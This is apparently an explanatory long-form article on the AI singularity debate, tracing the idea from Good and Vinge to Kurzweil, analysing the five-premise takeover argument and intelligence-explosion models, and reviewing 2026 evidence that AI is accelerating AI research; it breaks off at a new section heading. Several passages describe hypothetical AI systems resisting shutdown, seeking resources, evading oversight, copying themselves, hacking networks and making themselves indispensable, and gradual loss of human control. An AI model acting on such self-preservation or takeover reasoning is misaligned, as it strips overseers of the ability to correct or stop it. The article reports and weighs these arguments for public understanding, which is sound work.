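# The AI singularity: existential threat or distraction from present harms?

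## What is the singularity, and what is the dispute about?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a predicted point after which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. The feedback loop that would produce it, in which AI builds better AI at a growing rate, is called an intelligence explosion. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think this loop could end with machines in control and humanity extinct. Critics answer that these warnings serve the companies' interests and draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

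### From Good to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The first known use of the word for human history dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann was probably thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman machines.

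The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) described an "explosion" that would begin once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good thought it could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human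 intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Quotations often leave out that last condition, as the writer James Barrat points out, and most of the present dispute is about whether anyone can meet it. Good was hopeful in 1965, and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

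Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 opinion article and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He chose the term because our models of the world stop working at that point, since we cannot predict what minds much greater than our own will do. AI was the most discussed route, but Vinge saw others, including computer networks that "wake up" and direct links between brains and computers. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids the work merely lets another get there first. He thought the result could be physical extinction, which might not be the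 most frightening possibility, or a golden age in which people could live for as long as the universe lasts.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the hopeful version to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library), he defines the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He calls it "neither utopian nor dystopian", but the future he describes is much closer to utopia, with people merging with their machines and living as long as they want. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045.

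Kurzweil's evidence is a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* disputes this trend. Kurzweil's list of historical milestones omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the curve. The apparent acceleration may come from people remembering recent centuries in more detail than earlier ones. This criticism seriously weakens Kurzweil's case but barely affects Good's argument, which requires only a machine that can design a better one. The chapter's second objection applies to both arguments. Economists at Stanford and MIT calculated in 2020 that maintaining the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about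 18 times as much research effort as it had in 1971. If AI gets harder to improve in the same way, the cycle of self-improvement could slow down instead of accelerating.

How literally to take the word is a matter of taste. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the whole idea, distinguishes a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable results), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence really do go to infinity. The strict sense rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The first redesign takes two years by the calendar, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total is

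2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many generations of machines would fit into four years. That is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but machines could still become far faster and more intelligent than humans before they reached a physical limit.

Predictions of when the singularity will arrive have a poor record. Good expected the machine by 1978, and later expected it by the end of the century. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but later withdrew the estimate. Vinge's window and Kurzweil's first date have not yet passed.

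Good (in 1959), Vinge and Chalmers all describe the same mechanism, with two possible outcomes. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty as possible benefits, and an end to the human race as a possible danger. Optimists and pessimists about the singularity therefore agree with each other more than either group agrees with people who think it is fantasy.

### The terms of the dispute

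Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A single system that far outperformed the leading specialists in drug design, law and military planning would qualify, but a program that beats every grandmaster at chess and can do nothing else would not.

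Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) retells the standard example of failure, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody gives a very capable machine the goal of making paperclips, with no explicit safeguards, and it uses up all the Earth's resources, including people, to make more of them. The machine has no malice and does what it was built to do, but that is not what anyone wanted.

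A takeover would mean AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes a scenario of the kind researchers have in mind, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and cripples the infrastructure people depend on. If a program broke into one company's computers and engineers then switched it off, that would be a serious incident but well short of a takeover.

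An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, as would a takeover that left people alive and comfortable but permanently without any say in their future. A war that killed millions would not be one if civilisation recovered. When researchers give their odds of "doom", some mean extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two estimates of 10% may concern different events.

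Present harms are damage that AI already does or contributes to. For instance, facial recognition software misidentifies Black and brown faces, and police have arrested innocent people based on false matches. An essay in Scientific American argues that the real threat of AI is harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of wages, rather than an imagined threat of wiping out humanity.

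### The dispute since 2014

For decades the argument stayed among science fiction readers, internet forums and a few academics, until it reached a wider public in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists suggested in an Independent article, *Stephen Hawking*, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes how an intelligence explosion could go wrong, came out the same year and became a surprise bestseller. In December, Hawking told an interviewer that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, replied that people would stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time.

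Critics have called the singularity a distraction for nearly as long as it has had publicity. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his views implausible or thought they distracted from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems. The researchers had a point about the AI systems of the time, which could barely guide a robot to open a door.

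By 2023 AI systems could hold a conversation, and two open statements made an academic dispute political. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people have signed it. No executives of the leading AI companies supported it at the time. Elon Musk signed it, and was soon reported to be backing a chatbot of his own.

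Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the first work the letter cites, replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They added that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people see a product as an agent, when accountability belongs with its builders.

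The first objection is overstated. The letter asks whether we should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and it calls for watermarks on synthetic media and liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and Bender's group says it agrees with several of the letter's recommendations. Apart from the pause, the two sides disagreed more about what to fear than about what to do.

The second statement, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. None of Meta's leaders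 signed. The statement proposes no measures and doesn't call on any company to stop anything, which probably made it easier to sign. The press release says that the harms people already feel also need attention.

On the same day, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had speculated that the campaign might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then got a say when legislators wrote them. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position.

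The dispute reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The head of an alignment team there backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many readers took the fear as sincere. Others, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, saw "fear marketing" by a company weeks from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Senator Bernie Sanders had by then proposed a ban on superintelligence.

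### Two questions

The dispute involves two questions that people on both sides tend to treat as one. The first is whether AI takeover is a real danger. The second is how talk of takeover affects people and institutions, including whom it helps and whether it hides present harms. Critics who think it helps AI companies and hides those harms call it a smokescreen. Answering one question does not settle the other, since talk of takeover could hide present harms whether or not the danger is real.

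| | Talk of takeover works as a smokescreen | Talk of takeover does not work as a smokescreen |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover is a real danger** | A company warns of a danger that exists, and uses the warning to win rules that keep smaller rivals out while its current products go unexamined. | Researchers warn, governments act on the warning, and regulators pursue wrongful arrests as hard as before. |
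| **Takeover is not a real danger** | A company exaggerates the power of its product to impress investors, and legislators neglect the harm that the product does. | Researchers sincerely believe an argument that turns out to be wrong. Nobody profits from it, and work on present harms carries on. |

The rows oversimplify, because "real" is a matter of degree. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of a singularity was reason enough to study it.

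Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his warnings are a sales campaign. But a sincere warning can still be useful to a company, and it can also be mistaken. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, but he has also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Thelot's essay shows how easily an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the other. It compares the AI story with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world and finds the same sequence in each: a fallen present, a prophecy, a time of trial, a last-minute rescue and a paradise. The parallel is a good one, but it does not support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings should matter less to policy. An old plot may explain why people find the story gripping, while whether engineers could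 switch off a machine that plans better than they do depends on the machine and the engineers.

The questions are connected in two ways. First, a speaker's financial interest is a fair reason to trust their word less, though it doesn't weaken their arguments. Second, calling extinction risk a "distraction" implies both that attention has shifted to it and that it shouldn't have. Two people could agree on how much attention has moved from wrongful arrests to extinction but disagree about whether that was a mistake, because only one of them thinks takeover is likely.

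## How would machines take over, and does the argument hold?

The standard argument that AI could take over has five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research without human help.
2. When they do, each generation builds a better one at a growing rate, until there is superintelligence.
3. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, including one that no person would choose.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
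5. A superintelligence that acted on those reasons would prevail over the humans who opposed it.

If all five premises are true and nobody has managed to give the first superintelligence goals that suit us, a takeover follows. Good supplied the first two premises. Bostrom added the rest in *Superintelligence*, where he calls premise 3 the orthogonality thesis and premise 4 the instrumental convergence thesis. According to El Louadi (2025), who rejects the whole argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) but treat the outcome as certain.

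Small doubts about each of the five premises add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, because there are slower ways to lose control.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers splits the first half of the argument into three steps: there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then superintelligence. He supports the first step by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, an estimate that now looks cautious.

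The second step depends on how people build the first human-level system. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to make it produce greater-than-human intelligence. By contrast, engineers can usually improve a working machine learning algorithm or run it for longer.

The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain in one generation could lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep increasing forever but never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

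### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice the effort yields less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

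While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better AI means more and better researchers on the same computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. If R rises in step with A, the equation becomes

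growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes the previous time divided by 2^(λ − β).

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
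| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 75 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, which is the explosion Good described. In the bottom row, AI still improves itself without human help, but each improvement takes longer than the last. So a machine that can design a better machine is not enough for an explosion, although Good's original argument assumes it is.

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β as r, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then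 take about five weeks. But Tadepalli lists these estimates alongside one of 0.83 from computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for runaway growth anyway. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence arrives.

The simple equation counts research effort as one quantity, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency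 improved, the tasks that only humans can do would limit overall progress. Improving capability alone would spread the same computers over more and more tasks, leaving too few for each.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain number from a range, but he warns that this isn't the probability of one. It would be unwise to treat premise 2 as established or to dismiss it.

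### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest attack on premise 2 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that rapid growth is common but rarely sustained. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who predicts that AI will keep accelerating until it is far beyond us therefore needs strong evidence.

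His main objection is that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first, much like fishing in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. On his account, replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the easy discoveries are still gone.

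This is a serious problem for Bostrom. In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the notation above. His evidence was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he thought had required roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold, an objection critics also raise against Kurzweil.

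The same figure does much less to support Thorstad's wider case. The transistor count doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count, which puts r near 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress would still have exploded if research effort had risen in step with the number of transistors. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only when they are steep enough, and the estimates for AI fall on both sides of that threshold.

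Thorstad answers that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. However, whether a gain looks linear depends heavily on the units. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. This is a good reason to measure the loop in research work done per unit of computing power, as Tadepalli does, rather than in intelligence.

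Bottlenecks are harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. AI research has several candidates for that last tenth:

- **Experiments.** Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and software can't produce more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome turns on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. If they can't, an explosion from software alone would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed staff of humans could set one off without any AI, which is hard to believe.
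- **Training time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the top row of the table, the sixth doubling takes only about two.
- **Data.** AI can check its own attempts at mathematics or code quickly. In biology it may have to wait for an experiment in a real laboratory.

Chan and colleagues reply in part that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that researchers can already use small experiments to predict some of what happens at large scale. They acknowledge there isn't enough data to say how much either would help. Bottlenecks seem the most likely reason for premise 2 to fail, or for an explosion to stop early. Even if it stopped after five doublings, AI in the top row's scenario would be 32 times better in under three years.

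Physical limits matter less. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if they draw too much power. Growth must eventually stop, but what matters for a takeover is whether the ceiling is close to human ability. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that ceiling. On the top row of the table, a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would cut off only the last month or so of a 41-month explosion.

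### Is intelligence one thing?

The argument so far treats ability as a single quantity. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that reducing human intelligence to scores on a set of tasks is too simple, because intelligence takes many forms. A system could be excellent at mathematics but very bad at judging whether a person is lying.

Chalmers replies that the explosion doesn't require general intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. He calls it an open question whether other abilities would rise with it. Even a system that lacks an ability such as negotiation might be able to build another system that has it.

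The reply answers the objection to premise 2 but leaves premise 5 open to challenge. An explosion in programming ability would matter a great deal for computer security, but a takeover may also require persuasion, military planning and control of factories. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

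### Why would a machine oppose us?

A "goal" in premises 3 and 4 is an outcome that a system's behaviour steadily pushes towards. Having one doesn't require feelings or consciousness. The case for premise 3 is that a system can understand what people value without acting on it, just as a good fraudster understands what the victim wants.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Thorstad mentions the related possibility that greater intelligence would bring better moral reasoning, but only "given suitable moral motivation", and whether a superintelligent system would have that motivation is the point in dispute.

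Premise 3 is probably true, but it establishes only that bad goals are possible. The argument also needs a reason to expect them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives the usual reason, that people are bad at specifying what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Chalmers is more hopeful, because a system that values scientific progress, for example, would tend to build successors that value it too. If developers got the first generation's values right, later generations might keep them, though an error could be passed down in the same way.

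Premise 4 lists means that are useful for almost any end. Swoboda and colleagues name self-preservation, more resources, better thinking and protection of the system's existing goals. A machine wouldn't need malice or a survival instinct to pursue these. If its task is to cure a disease, it can't do so once somebody has switched it off, and it can do more with ten data centres than with one.

However, a system that has a reason to do something won't necessarily do it. A system with a small task that ends on Friday has little to gain from seizing a power station and a good deal to lose by trying. The danger is greatest with open-ended goals and with systems that would probably succeed if they tried. Premises 4 and 2 are also in tension. A machine that protects its goals has reason to worry that a more intelligent successor would have different ones, so it faces its own alignment problem. Chalmers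 suggests that such systems might decline to build successors for this kind of reason. He adds that a single system that did want successors could restart the process, unless others could already block it.

### Would people have chances to stop it?

Bostrom's case for premise 5 depends heavily on how quickly superintelligence arrives. If it takes days or months, one project is likely to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and its system could become the single dominant power, whereas over decades rivals would have time to compete and governments to react. Doubts about premise 2 therefore also apply to premise 5.

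Richards and colleagues argue that humans would have many chances to intervene. AI runs on electricity, chips and cables that people produce and maintain. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. People could stop at any step. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would try to preserve humans because it would see that it depends on them, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that anyone worried about an all-powerful, malevolent computer should not build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly from people misusing it.

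Swoboda and colleagues reply that chances to stop a superintelligence after it arrives are of little use. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, break into networks, copy itself to many places and make itself so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster. Some of this follows too easily from defining superintelligence as far better than humans at nearly everything. Being very good at planning doesn't by itself produce a working chip factory, and believers in premise 5 need to explain how a machine would overcome this physical dependence.

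AI's dependence on human labour offers less protection than Richards and colleagues suppose. It is a good argument against early extinction, since a system that needed people to run the power stations would have every reason to keep them alive, but a weak one against loss of control. Kings have always depended on farmers for food and ruled them all the same. Likewise, a system that controlled governments and companies would have taken over even if people still ran the power stations.

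The remaining option is to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising than trying to stop later, but they see two difficulties. First, new abilities can appear in AI models without warning, so developers may not know which system is the dangerous one. Second, rivals would all have to hold back together, and no leading laboratory joined even the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter asked for. Pinker's advice would work well if there were only one developer, but competition discourages restraint. When Chalmers raised the question at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Vinge had said much the same in 1993.

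Even so, Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to go ahead. This makes Premise 5 a prediction about politics as much as about technology.

### Losing control without an explosion

The argument that machines could take over doesn't strictly need premise 2. Chan and colleagues describe how people could lose control as they hand over more of AI research. They would have fewer chances to notice faults and, over time, less of the skill needed to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could also pass those goals on to the models it helps build. An explosion would make these problems worse, but they could also arise at the ordinary pace of progress.

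The same could happen outside the laboratory. A ministry might let AI handle benefit claims, then budget forecasts, then the drafting of rules, and stop hiring specialists because it no longer needs them. Twenty years later, officials would still have the legal power to switch the system off, but nobody would know how to run the ministry without it. If most institutions went the same way, and the systems served goals that people no longer endorsed, machines would have taken control without any single event that looked like a takeover. Some researchers whom Swoboda and colleagues cite expect a severe AI disaster to unfold this way, with existing problems gradually getting worse.

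Other writers keep the idea of a power-seeking machine but give it more ordinary abilities. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 version, the machine relies on hacking, money, social influence, coordination and access to weapons. Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but thinks they face three difficulties that Bostrom's argument does not.

One objection is that a slow rise gives people and rival systems time to respond. This is true, but a gradual loss of control may never alarm people enough to use that time, and competition could push companies to hand over more control. Another objection is that less powerful systems would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. This comparison is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the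 risk of permanent loss of control, which need not involve destroying anything.

Thorstad's last objection is that if the danger is far off, safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless by the time it arrives, and later generations will be richer and better informed. This objection is weaker now than when he made it. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and a slow loss of control would begin with decisions companies are already making about what to delegate to AI.

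## Do today's AI systems show what the takeover argument predicts?

Researchers can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but they can check what the takeover argument predicts about current systems. If the argument is right, AI should be doing a growing share of AI research, and progress should be speeding up as a result. Training should sometimes give models aims that nobody chose, and capable models should sometimes break rules or deceive people when that helps them succeed. Researchers looked for each of these signs in 2026.

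### Longer and longer tasks

The most quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model itself may need only minutes.

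In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

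An explosion requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so fast exponential growth is not yet one. The doubling time has shrunk since 2019, but perhaps not recently. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already put it at 89 days for models released since 2024. The January and November estimates use different tasks, so the gap between them means little, but they show no clear further speed-up.

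The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 26 AI models, found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, so it can't explain the growth in their horizons since then.

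A bigger worry is that the tasks may not resemble real work. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR estimated that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes the automatic tests in one popular benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

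An 80% success rate is a strict standard, and the gap is smaller at 50%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a real 50% horizon of about three hours, perhaps a ninth of the best result on METR's tasks. Three hours of unsupervised research would have seemed extraordinary in 2024, but an agent that fails half the time still needs a person to check its work.

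### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from inside Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

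Most of what the public can check is one index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

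The report changed some forecasts a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that during 2027 AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The most bullish of them had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models. Claude may also be leading the more routine projects, so its share of the progress could be smaller than its share of the work.

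A change in training methods is a plausible rival explanation for the speed-up. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled at that time. Nobody credited AI assistants, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an industry-wide acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but finds no acceleration on one of its four measures.

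METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so it and nostalgebraist disagree about how much they contributed. The next year or so should help to settle this, because a new training technique raises the pace once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it. The size of any speed-up will still be open to argument, because benchmark scores are better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues at length.

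Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

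That looks like the start of an explosion, but ordinary causes might explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have since remarked that two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use longer output, which loss does not capture. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development.

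Together, the evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at the leading companies, though the size of the speedup is hard to determine. It is much weaker evidence that these speedups have begun to produce further speedups.

### Where AI research still needs people

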